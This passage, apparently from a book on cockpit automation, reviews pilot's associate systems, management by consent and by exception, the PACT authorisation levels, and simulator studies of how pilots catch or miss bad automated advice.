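Encoding tactical knowledge was also laborious. Engineers on the Pilot's Associate had to write the same tactics in several forms because the planner and the display software each needed its own version. Every new weapon or tactic required changes throughout the system. Miller and Riley described a learning program that analyzed pilots' actions in a simulator to explain why they had achieved a known goal. It cut the time to add a tactical plan from about a week to an hour. Miller and Riley still thought it would be impossible to field one general associate that gave substantial help, because pilots and units differ too much in how they work.

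The groups at the 1994 workshop added cost and pilots' anxiety to the list. One group complained that little had happened in four years and that researchers kept reinventing the same ideas. It recommended starting with a single component, probably one that monitored the health of the aircraft's systems, and adding others as trust grew. Its members thought a full electronic crew member was not yet affordable or technically possible. Another group worried about certification, which has since become a larger question for software that learns from data.

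The Army built on the Air Force's work, and Lockheed's prototypes gave pilots many chances to change the requirements, according to AGARD's *Knowledge Based Functions in Aerospace Systems*, a NATO lecture series. But even after a promising simulator trial, much work remains before every squadron can use and maintain the equipment.

### ALIAS and the newer assistants

DARPA returned to the subject in the mid-2010s with ALIAS, the Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System. The earlier associates helped a full crew make decisions. ALIAS was meant to let existing aircraft fly with fewer people on board, so it had to operate the controls. Aurora Flight Sciences put a robotic arm in the copilot's seat, and the arm flew small aircraft and landed a simulated Boeing 737. Sikorsky connected its autonomy software to the flight controls of a Black Hawk helicopter.

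In February 2022, two pilots taxied that Black Hawk onto a runway at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, turned a cockpit switch from "2" to "0" and got out. The helicopter then flew for about half an hour with nobody aboard. Turning the switch is a very broad form of standing consent, because it covers a whole flight instead of one action. In 2024 DARPA paid Sikorsky to fit the software to an experimental Army Black Hawk, and in 2025 the company showed a version of the helicopter with no cockpit.

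Operators of Sikorsky's system can enter the mission on a tablet, so the software has less to infer about what they want. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, combined inference with direct input in its Digital Copilot for private pilots, who often fly alone. Aviation Today's *Can General Aviation Use Digital Co-Pilot* (2017) describes algorithms that estimate the pilot's intent from altitude, airspeed and direction of flight. The pilot can also tell the program the plan, and the program then monitors progress against it. This takes a moment but removes one source of error, as long as the pilot also tells the program when the plan changes.

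Onken's successors at Bundeswehr University Munich have continued to work on when an assistant should step in. The university's *Operator/Pilot Assistance* describes systems that hold back while a mission is going well and intervene more strongly as a problem becomes more urgent. This follows from Onken's two requirements, to direct the pilot's attention first and to reduce the load only if that was not enough. The gradual approach keeps the pilot involved for as long as possible, but it means that the strongest intervention comes when the pilot has the least time to assess it.

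*Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes such an associate, built into a military helicopter simulator. The associate identifies the crew's workload and their current and future tasks, then changes how much it helps and which tasks the automation takes on. The 1998 trial of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate had left out this kind of task sharing. With task sharing, an error in estimating intent or workload can affect who does a task as well as what a screen displays.

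Civil researchers are also testing assistants. In the European Union's JARVIS project, DLR tested an AI-based digital assistant in three phases of flight. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that the study examined how the assistant affected pilots' situational awareness, workload and decisions. CASSY's designers hoped to improve largely the same things three decades earlier.

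DLR has also tested a tablet app that helps pilots choose another airport when something disrupts a flight. Most pilots who used it in a simulator said it helped them decide faster, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *German Aerospace Center tests support systems for single- and two-pilot cockpits*. Deciding faster is useful when fuel is low, but the pilots' statements do not show whether they chose better airports or would have noticed a poor suggestion.

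A separate DLR project put the second crew member on the ground. Airline pilots acted as remote copilots for single-pilot aircraft, and each could be responsible for up to eight aircraft. They found the workstation intuitive and could give effective support. A human copilot can ask what the pilot intends, which avoids much of the inference that associate software needs. However, a copilot supporting eight aircraft may have to work out the situation in one of them from the beginning when its pilot calls for help.

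## How consent is written into the system

An advisory system with a sound plan still needs the pilot's permission to carry it out, and engineers have to specify that permission in as much detail as any diagnostic rule. They decide what the system proposes, what it shows the pilot, which action counts as consent, how long the system waits, what happens if the pilot does nothing, and how the pilot can withdraw consent.

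The Airbus A320's flight management computer calculates where the aircraft should leave its cruising altitude, but the descent does not begin until a pilot sets a lower altitude and consents by pushing a knob. Doing nothing counts as refusal. If the crew forgets, the aircraft stays level, which is safe for the moment but may mean a steeper descent later. If a missile were approaching a fighter, treating inaction as refusal could be fatal. The best default therefore depends on whether it would be worse to act without consent or fail to act.

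### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale of such arrangements comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that he and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter the common idea at the time that a system was either automated or not.

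The usual wording of the levels comes from a version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The right-hand column below, on the effect of silence, is not part of their scale.

| Level | What the computer does | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the choice to a few | No action |
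| 4 | Suggests one | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | The action goes ahead |
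| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | The action goes ahead |

On the levels-of-automation scale, management by consent corresponds to level 5 and management by exception to level 6. If the pilot doesn't respond, the system does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6. The scale has no separate level for standing consent, which the crew gives in advance. Spoilers that rise at touchdown would look like level 7, even though the crew consented by arming them during the approach.

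The scale also leaves out much of what a designer has to decide. Level 6 allows "restricted time" for a veto, which could mean two seconds or two minutes. Critics complained that the levels gave no guidance on designing a system, and Sheridan replied that the original report was never meant to give any.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman called the scale "mind-limiting" because it has only one dimension, so more automation always means less human control. He argued that designers should aim for high levels of both automation and control. The A320's descent fits his argument fairly well, since the automation can fly all of it but the pilot controls when it starts.

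Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already refined the scale by separating four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage, which a single number for the whole system cannot show. SECURE, for example, automated most of the work in the first three stages and left the fourth entirely to the pilot.

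A more recent approach defines each level of automation by the actions the automation may take. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) does this, though not for aviation. A pilot could check a list of actions more easily than a number, but the list would still need to specify when the pilot agrees to each action.

### Consent and exception as ways of managing

Charles Billings of NASA brought the terms "management by consent" and "management by exception" into cockpit design. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Research Council study of air traffic control, also uses his definition of human-centred automation, which is automation designed to cooperate with people towards stated objectives.

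Under management by consent, as Billings described it in 1991, automation works by itself towards goals the pilot has set, but needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase of flight and certain critical procedures. Under management by exception, the automation can do everything the mission requires, and does so unless the pilot objects. The flight management systems of the time mostly worked by exception. They flew the programmed route until the crew changed it, often because a controller had asked for something different. The A320's descent was the first example of management by consent that Billings knew of in aircraft automation.

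A pilot's consent can cover more than the single action approved at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's automation scale. A pilot who starts an A320's descent agrees to a long series of changes in thrust and pitch without approving each one. This keeps the number of requests down, but the pilot has to understand the whole phase of flight to know what the agreement covers.

Billings favoured consent because it keeps pilots involved and aware of what the automation is about to do, and gives them a chance to stop it. He thought it might become more important as decision-making software reached the cockpit. But he insisted on *informed* consent, and wanted research on how to keep approval from becoming perfunctory. Adding more buttons would not solve the problem, because pilots resent tasks that only prove they are present, and find ways round them.

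Under one of his proposals, when a route change arrived from the ground by data link, the flight management system would show the pilot its consequences before the pilot accepted it. An earlier descent, for instance, might look harmless until the display showed the fuel remaining at the destination. Even a well-presented request can fail if the pilot misses a problem in it, and *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems* reports that pilots often missed conflicts in what they were approving, especially under time pressure.

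Billings also thought that decision-making systems should probably not adapt themselves, because pilots need automation they can predict. A decade later, British researchers took a different view and designed a system that would change its own level of automation during a flight, but only under rules the pilot had agreed to beforehand.

### PACT and the Cognitive Cockpit

The British work grew out of an idea called the Safety Net. From the late 1980s, researchers in aviation medicine considered equipment that would take control from a fighter pilot who had blacked out or become disoriented, then return it when the pilot recovered. Taylor, Brown and Dickson (2002), in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, recall that aircrew cautiously accepted the idea, but that overriding the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell".

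The Cognitive Cockpit, a three-year project for the Ministry of Defence, offered an answer to this objection. If the pilot agreed in advance to what the automation could do, it would be using authority the pilot had delegated. The project had three main programs. One estimated the pilot's condition from brain activity, heart rate, gaze and use of the controls. Another assessed the aircraft and its surroundings and recommended actions. The third tracked the mission's tasks and managed the displays.

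The recommendations came from a knowledge base. *Situation Assessor Support System* (Shadbolt, Tennison and colleagues, 2000) describes how engineers built it in sessions with Royal Air Force and Royal Navy aircrew, using four sample situations. The knowledge base covered mission progress, the health of the aircraft's systems, defence against missiles, rerouting and attacks on targets.

Permission was the job of PACT, which stands for Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks. It has six levels:

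| Level | Computer's autonomy | Pilot's authority | Information the pilot receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Automatic | Full | Can interrupt | Whether the function is on or off, warnings of failure, and performance only if required |
| 4: Direct Support | Advises an action and takes it unless the pilot revokes it | Can revoke the action | Feedback on the action and alerts if it fails |
| 3: In Support | Advises, and acts if the pilot authorises it | Accepts the advice and authorises the action | Advice beforehand, feedback afterwards and alerts if the action fails |
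| 2: Advisory | Advises only | Accepts the advice | Advice beforehand |
| 1: At Call | Advises only when the pilot asks | Full | Advice on request |
| 0: Commanded | None | Full | None from the computer |

In PACT, level 3 is management by consent and level 4 is management by exception. PACT has no equivalent of the higher levels on the older scale, where the computer decides whether to inform the human. The names of the four middle levels come from British Army terms for kinds of support, which Taylor and colleagues expected military users to recognise.

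Each task had its own level, so jamming an enemy radar could be set to level 3 and releasing flares to level 5. Taylor and colleagues call the agreed setting for a task a "contract", a word borrowed from aircrew in air defence. A pilot could keep a preferred default, choose a level while planning the mission, or change it in flight by voice, on a touch screen or with buttons on the throttle and stick. The system could also change the level itself, under conditions the pilot had already accepted.

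### The chaff contract

Chaff is a cloud of reflective strips that an aircraft releases to confuse radar. In the Cognitive Cockpit's main example, the pilot sets chaff release to level 5, so the system releases it without requesting approval. Under the contract, the level can also drop to 4, 2 or 0 in certain circumstances, such as when less than 30 percent of the chaff remains.

A drop in level makes sense because each release now uses a larger share of the remaining chaff. But the three permitted levels would have very different effects. At level 4, the system announces a release and carries it out unless the pilot stops it. At level 2, it recommends a release, but the pilot has to carry it out. At level 0, it offers no help, and the pilot has to remember to release chaff while dealing with the missile.

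Taylor and colleagues do not explain why the contract excludes levels 3 and 1. They may have worried that a busy pilot would fail to authorise a release at level 3, but a busy pilot would also get no chaff at levels 2 and 0.

Their storyboard illustrates the contract with a scripted mission in which a pilot escapes after attacking an airfield. A warning receiver detects the radar of a surface-to-air missile. The system offers to jam the radar, then suggests a turn that the pilot must fly. It announces automatic chaff, finds that less than 30 percent remains and drops to level 4. Nine seconds after the first warning, it reports that the chaff dispenser has failed.

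Two requests in that sequence look similar but treat silence in opposite ways:

| | Jamming, level 3 | Chaff, level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the pilot | "Option jam" | "About to chaff" |
| What counts as a yes | Accepting | Accepting or doing nothing |
| What happens if time runs out | The offer lapses | The system releases the chaff |
| Feedback if the action goes ahead | "Jamming commenced" | "Chaff deployed" |

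A pilot who froze would therefore get the chaff but not the jamming. The pilot may have wanted this when choosing the levels. In flight, however, the pilot has to tell which kind of request is on the screen, mainly from the words "option" and "about to".

The pilot then looks down to restart the failed dispenser while a missile approaches, and the system repeats a spoken warning until he acknowledges it. An automatic evasive manoeuvre begins at level 5, but the pilot interrupts it five seconds before impact and flies his own. The missile explodes 200 metres away. The pilot can interrupt the system even at the highest level, but because the escape was scripted, it can't show whether his manoeuvre was better than the one he cancelled.

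### Raising support as a pilot becomes disoriented

Spatial disorientation is a false sense of the aircraft's position, attitude or motion. For example, if an aircraft accelerates with its nose down, the pilot's inner ear can register level flight. Taylor and colleagues cite a study of US Air Force accidents from 1991 to 2000, in which disorientation accounted for about 20 percent of accidents in the most serious class and led to 60 deaths.

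Specialists distinguish pilots who are unaware that they are disoriented, pilots who are aware of it and trying to cope, and pilots who are aware of it but can't overcome it. PACT would raise the level of support roughly in step:

| Function | Unaware | Aware and trying to cope | Aware but unable to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 3 | From 3 to 4 |
| Ground collision avoidance | From 2 to 3 | From 3 to 4 | Level 4 |
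| Mission replanning | No change | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 |
| Defence against missiles | Level 3 | From 3 to 4 | Level 4 |

An unaware pilot is the hardest to detect because heart rate, speech and brain activity may all look normal, whereas a pilot fighting the controls gives much clearer signs of needing help. The system has to detect that the aircraft is drifting from its planned path and that the pilot isn't correcting it. Flight data may show the drift clearly but can't show whether the pilot intends it, so the system first responds mildly, with spoken prompts such as "check altitude".

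Flight control stops at level 4, not level 5, even when the pilot can't recover the aircraft. At level 4, the aircraft recovers itself unless the pilot revokes the action. Taylor and colleagues describe such a temporary takeover as having "implicit or explicit pilot consent". They do not define the phrase, but their levels suggest that consent is explicit when the pilot selects a recovery or authorises one at level 3, and implicit when the pilot lets a level 4 action go ahead, having agreed before the flight that the system could move to that level.

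The second kind may involve very little, as the storyboard for the worst case shows. Automatic recovery begins with the aircraft 1,000 feet above the ground, its nose 18 degrees down and its wings rolled 145 degrees to the left. If it were flying in the direction its nose pointed at 450 knots, the speed planned for that part of the route, it would hit the ground in about four seconds. The system announces "auto recovery" and "brace, brace". A pilot who stays silent may agree, or may be unable to speak or move.

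The authority for the recovery comes from the contract made on the ground, and the pilot's silence adds very little. The right to revoke also has a drawback here, because a disoriented pilot may feel that a correct recovery is wrong and stop it. Level 5 would not remove that danger, since the pilot could still interrupt.

The evidence for this part of the scheme is thin. A project test pilot repeatedly flew the missile and rerouting events, and the team demonstrated an earlier version of the storyboard to the Ministry of Defence in March 2001. The disorientation episodes came later and were only walked through on paper. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that they still had to collect the expert knowledge needed to advise a pilot with reduced abilities.

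### Three ways to send one report

The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate used pre-approval to decide who should do a task. When a crew meets an unexpected enemy, someone has to send a spot report describing the threat. Miller describes three arrangements that the pilots could authorise:

- The copilot prepares and sends the report alone.
- The automation prepares it, and the copilot gives final approval.
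- The automation prepares and sends it with no approval.

The software could choose only from arrangements the pilots had authorised. Pilots could also mark one as strongly preferred, and designers recorded these choices before the mission. But a preference was only one factor in the software's scoring, and a large enough reduction in workload could outweigh it.

A crew might authorise all three arrangements but prefer the one with the copilot's approval. When the copilot becomes very busy, the software may send the report unread. If the report contains a wrong position, nobody on board has had a chance to catch the mistake. A crew that always wants a final check has to withhold permission for the third arrangement. That would guarantee the check, but the report might wait until the copilot has time to read it.

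The associate's 1998 trial left out task allocation, so it could not show whether pilots understood this difference between a preference and a limit.

### When nobody foresaw the situation

Standing consent caused problems long before PACT. After the Second World War, civil operators bought surplus military aircraft, some of which were very hard to control if an engine failed during or just after take-off. Manufacturers fitted some of them with automatic feathering, which detects a loss of thrust and turns the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow to reduce drag. By arming the device, pilots agreed in advance to let it shut down a failed engine, and it then acted without further warning. It gave vital help when it worked properly, but several accidents followed when it shut down sound engines, which the pilots had not agreed to.

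Even an elaborate contract, like any set of written rules, covers only what its writers anticipated, which is why the National Research Council thought that people's experience and judgement would still be needed. The chaff contract, for example, allows for a low stock, but if its writers did not consider a faulty warning receiver, the system could use up the chaff on a missile that does not exist.

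Contracts that are each sensible alone can also conflict. Late in the storyboard, the pilot has a fuel leak and shows signs of stress and reduced capacity. The system raises jamming and flares from level 3 to level 4 because he may be slow to respond, but lowers the missile avoidance manoeuvre from 3 to 2 because fuel is short. The pilot gets less help with evasive flying when the system has assessed him as less able to do it. Saving fuel may still be the right priority, but a pilot who approved the two contracts separately on the ground might not have pictured them applying together.

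Taylor and colleagues have several answers to this kind of objection. The pilot can change a level in flight, inspect the conditions behind a change, and override that change. When the imaginary pilot asks why the levels have moved, the system gives the reason as "reduced pilot capacity". The contracts also include fallback levels, so permission does not have to be all or nothing. Taylor and colleagues also think that, for a pilot who can still function, help that keeps the pilot in control is probably always preferable to automatic control.

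These answers work best when the pilot has time to use them. A pilot who notices an unsuitable contract in cruise can change it with a spoken command, but probably can't do so in the nine seconds between a missile warning and a failed dispenser. If the pilot has lost consciousness, only conditions written beforehand can limit what the system does.

### Keeping track of many contracts

A pilot using PACT would have to know the current level of each important task and how that level might change. The storyboard alone involves flight control, ground collision avoidance, replanning, jamming, chaff, flares, decoys and evasive manoeuvres. If each of these eight functions had only two possible levels, there would be 256 combinations. The pilot would not need to memorise them all, but could meet one in flight that nobody had rehearsed.

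The levels are hard to follow even in the storyboard. Flares are at level 5 when the first missile approaches. About a minute later, the storyboard lists their planned level for the same phase of the mission as 3 and raises it to 4. An adaptive rule may have changed the level in between, but the storyboard does not mention one. The evasive manoeuvre has the same discrepancy. A pilot under attack would have much less time than a reader to work out which level applied.

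The designers' main reply is that PACT is deliberately simple. It has only three primary modes (commanded, assisted and automatic), with four levels within the assisted mode. Pilots can set tasks in groups instead of one by one, and each term has the same meaning for every task. The project's task display listed pending, active and completed tasks, with each task's default level and permitted alternatives.

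A display helps, but an A320 accident suggests it may not be enough. In the Indian Airlines accident at Bangalore, the flying pilot seems to have recognised too late that both flight directors needed to be in a different mode for the final approach. The aircraft displayed all its modes in text, including the one it was in. Billings thought the problem was more likely a poor understanding of how several automated systems interacted. If he was right, a pilot could read every PACT level correctly and still misjudge what the system would do next.

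The storyboard has a related weakness. The pilot keeps looking down at his displays, which is one sign that he is in trouble, but the system then presents its changes to the defensive settings on a head-down page that he has to study if he wants to check them all. Short spoken messages would let him look outside, but he would hear each change only once and have to remember it.

### Taking permission back

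Pilots also need a practical way to withdraw consent. Piper once fitted some of its light aircraft with a device that lowered the landing gear when it sensed low speed and low power, to prevent landings with the wheels up. A pilot who wanted to practise slow flight at altitude could override the device, but only by pressing a bypass switch continuously. This was tiring, and it was difficult when flying the aircraft and adjusting the power needed both hands.

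A single press that cancels the action is easier, though it can leave the aircraft in an awkward state. Sheridan's laboratory ran into this problem in the late 1970s with an experimental robot arm. An operator could program the arm to unscrew a nut by turning it, pulling, measuring the resistance and repeating until the nut came free. Pressing "execute" gave permission for the whole sequence. The operator could end it with a stop button or by pulling on the hand controller, whose movements the arm normally copied. By then the arm and the controller could be in different positions, so the software needed a special takeover stage to realign them before manual control resumed.

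If a pilot revokes an automatic recovery halfway through, the aircraft may still be banked steeply and close to the ground. The pilot has to finish the manoeuvre from there, because the aircraft can't pause in the air while the pilot works out what is happening.

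## Whether pilot consent catches bad advice

A pilot's right to refuse a proposal protects the aircraft only if the pilot notices when a proposal is wrong. Researchers have studied this since about 1990, mostly in simulators, with airline pilots and sometimes students. Most of their experiments tested how people respond to a computer's advice, and few had a button for giving consent. The results are still useful, because a pilot who acts on bad advice would probably have approved it.

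### What pilots prefer

Researchers surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, in which automation acts only after they approve, and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical.

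Automation can reasonably handle a minor task without asking, since a mistake would do little harm. The choice is harder when pilots are busy or short of time, because they have little attention for answering requests but also little for noticing an unwanted action in time to stop it. Pilots may also simply expect the automation to be right.

In the same survey, 78.2 percent of the pilots said that automation had surprised them. Many also said that overriding it was too easy, too difficult or both. A pilot could hold both views after, for example, disconnecting the autopilot by accident on one flight and struggling to override it on another. But a survey only records what pilots value, and a pilot who prefers to be asked may still approve a bad proposal.

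### Conflicts hidden in a proposal

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots could make informed decisions about what the automation proposed. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to clearances from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, in which either the clearance had incompatible goals or the automation carried out a sound clearance inappropriately.

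For example, a controller might tell a crew to cross a waypoint lower and slower than the aircraft can manage, since it is hard to slow down in a steep descent. Or when a crew enters a new arrival runway, the flight management system might make the change but also delete an altitude limit they had entered earlier.

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and failed to stop the automation. They did particularly badly when the problem was in how the automation carried out a clearance, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. The deleted altitude limit would be an example. A pilot who checks the runway will find that it has changed, and may see no reason to check anything else.

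Olson and Sarter attributed the misses to poor feedback and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do. Pilots judge a proposal against what they expect, so an extra change does not stand out if they have no clear expectation. This supports Billings's idea of displaying the consequences of a route change before the pilot accepts it. A message that only repeats the pilot's request would leave out the extra changes, which pilots miss most often.

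### Automation surprises

An automation surprise occurs when a person fails to track or anticipate what the automation is doing, and it then does something unintended. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, traced such failures through the stages of a pilot's work. A pilot planning an instruction may misunderstand how the automation will respond, or may have learned the right procedure in training but fail to recall it in flight. A wrong entry made before taxiing may have no effect until hours later. People are also poor at watching for rare events, so pilots who have handed over a task often fail to notice when it goes wrong.

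Autopilot modes cause some of the worst surprises because the same input can produce very different behaviour in different modes. In January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to program a descent path of about three degrees. The autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway. The crew had given the instruction themselves, so asking them to confirm it would have helped only if the display had made the resulting descent rate obvious.

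On 26 April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300-600 approaching Nagoya accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing. The autopilot trimmed the nose up while the pilots tried to continue down using the elevator, the main pitch control. They did not realize what was opposing them, and the autopilot's design at the time did not let them override it by pushing on the controls. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Formally, the pilots had consented to the go-around, because the copilot had selected the mode, even though he had not meant to.

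Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, observed that new technology often makes new demands on its users, and that these tend to come at the busiest or most critical times. Requests for consent could easily do the same, because an advisory system has the most to propose when many things are going wrong.

### When the computer suggests a route first

A pilot who considers a problem before seeing the computer's answer might judge that answer better. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the work between pilot and computer. They randomly assigned 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 flying hours, to three versions of a planning program, ten to each. After about an hour and a half of training, each pilot decided how to handle bad weather in four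 cases.

In every version, the pilot could draw a route on a weather map, and the computer would calculate the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. The second version could also search for the shortest route within limits the pilot set on turbulence and rain. The third version had both functions and suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

Smith and colleagues deliberately chose one case in which the automatic suggestion was poor. The aircraft was flying from Cheyenne to San Antonio and could not climb above 33,000 feet, but some thunderstorms ahead reached 43,000 feet. The computer suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily grow together, although a western route was better. The computer treated the forecast as certain, so it counted a narrow gap on the forecast map as safe.

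| Version of the program | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route |
|---|---|
| Pilot draws routes | 1 of 10 |
| Pilot draws routes or asks the computer for one | 3 of 10 |
| Computer also suggests a route unprompted | 4 of 10 |

Four pilots chose the poor route when the computer suggested it, compared with one when pilots had to draw their own. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 30 percent of the time. Smith and colleagues also had the pilots think aloud as they worked, and these comments are better evidence.

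Those comments do not suggest that the pilots accepted whatever the computer offered. In this case, pilots who received an automatic suggestion were more likely than the others to examine routes on both sides of the weather. Several worked out the western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for its last third and rejected it for that reason alone. They then returned to the eastern route without considering what would happen if the forecast for the storms beside it was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

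In an earlier case, drawing the route seems to have prompted the pilots to think about the forecast. On a flight from near Portland to the Chicago area, the computer's route passed north of a line of storms. Pilots who drew their own route had to select it waypoint by waypoint. At one waypoint, they could see that turning south early would take them close to the forecast storms, and some began to ask what would happen if the storms moved further north. Six of the ten chose a wider detour, and only two chose the computer's route. Most pilots who were shown the computer's route viewed it on the national map and concluded that it looked fine.

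Some pilots also chose poor routes when they worked without suggestions. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, four of the ten pilots who had to draw their routes went south of a storm, which took about eight minutes longer than going north and used about 3 percent more fuel. Three of the ten had not looked at the wind map and did not realise they would meet strong headwinds. In the San Antonio case, one pilot, also working without suggestions, drew a route all the way round the eastern side of the storms that used 24 percent more fuel than the western route. The pilot had decided on one waypoint at a time and never compared the two sides as a whole.

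These results suggest that, if time allows, the system should ask for consent after the pilot has looked at the evidence. They also make it hard to argue for simply giving the pilot more of the work. Smith and colleagues proposed that the computer display the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose, but did not test this.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, divide the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. A pilot makes an omission error by missing a problem that the aid failed to report, and a commission error by following the aid when it is wrong.

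Consent can prevent only commission errors. If a monitoring program misses a failed pump, it proposes no action for the pilot to refuse. An aid that makes pilots less watchful could therefore cause harm that no approval step would catch.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this effect on 80 students in a basic flight simulator. Half flew with an automated aid and half relied on the instruments alone. The students with the aid had a much lower response rate than the others, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report on the same line of research, compares performance on identical events with and without an aid. It attributes the omission errors to the presence of the aid and rules out general complacency. But people with the aid did modestly better on the other events, so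 the aid's overall value would depend on how often it failed.

Students in a basic simulator lack the training and experience of airline crews, so Mosier, Skitka and others tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which display flight information on computer screens. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that these pilots were also likely to "remember" cues that had never been present. When explaining their decisions afterwards, the pilots described the cues they would have expected to see if the automation had been right.

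These false memories are a problem for any system that relies on the pilot to check its advice. A pilot who approves an engine shutdown may sincerely report having confirmed the fire on the gauges when the readings were normal. An investigator or designer who relied on that report would conclude that the pilot had checked the gauges and that they had falsely indicated a fire.

Researchers have since also found automation bias among users of AI, including in medical diagnosis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. An error rate measured in a flight simulator may therefore not apply to a different cockpit, let alone another field.

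### Being told what is wrong or what to do

A status display describes a problem and leaves the response to the pilot, while a command display recommends a response. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared the two using in-flight icing, where a wrong diagnosis is especially dangerous. Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall, meaning that the surface no longer produces enough lift. The recoveries are nearly opposite, since a pilot lowers the nose for a wing stall but raises it for a tailplane stall.

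Pilots also have little other evidence to check an icing aid's advice against. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey of regional airline pilots in which 93 percent said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. Many cannot see the tailplane from the cockpit, and darkness can hide the wing too. Only 386 pilots replied to the 6,407 questionnaires, so the percentage may not be representative.

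In the experiment, 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking ice can cause. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had none. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that located the ice, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. The displays' information was right 70 percent of the time.

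Bragg and colleagues give these stall rates, which combine the two displays:

| Information from the aid | Approaches ending in a stall |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

Accurate advice cut the stall rate from 30 percent to 18 percent, while inaccurate advice raised it to 89 percent. If these rates applied to every approach, pilots using an aid that was right 70 percent of the time would stall in about 39 percent of approaches (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), more than without the aid. The aid would have to be right about 83 percent of the time to match the 30 percent rate without it. The required accuracy may be higher still, because pilots might trust a more reliable aid more and check it less.

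Wrong information did the most harm when it came from a command display or when the type of icing was unfamiliar. This fits the flight-planning results. A command lets the pilot act without choosing a response, whereas a pilot who is told only where the ice is supposed to be has to choose one, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft's behaviour does not match that location.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, thought a command display might be better when the pilot must respond immediately, as in a stall, even though it would sometimes be wrong. They favoured a status display when there was more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. These criteria conflict in a stall near the ground, where the pilot must act immediately and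 a wrong action could be disastrous.

This evidence favours consent requests that give the diagnosis as well as the proposed action. With "Tailplane ice: raise the nose?", the pilot can compare the diagnosis with the feel of the aircraft, which "Raise the nose?" alone does not allow. The experiment did not test a message that combined the two, and a pilot might still read only the command.

### Refusing good advice

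Pilots can also refuse correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the general public made an identification, then received advice that sometimes contradicted it. Both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The participants were not pilots, and having already committed to an answer probably made them more reluctant to change it. A pilot who receives a diagnosis before forming an opinion may be easier to mislead.

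False alarms also make people less willing to comply. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes an experiment in which student pilots did a tracking task resembling flight control while an alert helped them watch for traffic conflicts. When the alert produced more false alarms, the pilots complied with it less often and performed better at the tracking task. They had reason to shift their attention to tracking, since each alert was less likely to indicate a real conflict, although any alert still could be real.

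Airline crews also often fail to fly resolution advisories as instructed, though sometimes with good reason. An approval step meant to filter out bad advice is therefore likely to filter out some good advice too.

### Stepping in too early or too late

Designers could avoid frequent requests for consent by letting the automation act and having a person step in only when something goes wrong. Dekker and Woods (1999) argued in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* that this puts the supervisor in a double bind. Their evidence comes from air traffic control, where planners wanted aircraft to choose their own routes and controllers to handle only exceptions.

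Four controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot were briefed on the proposed rules and given an incident to resolve. Two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft lost its radio, and possibly its altitude reporting and collision avoidance equipment. It had just reported starting a climb, so nobody knew its altitude. The group could not agree whether the aircraft would continue to its home base or divert to the nearest suitable airport.

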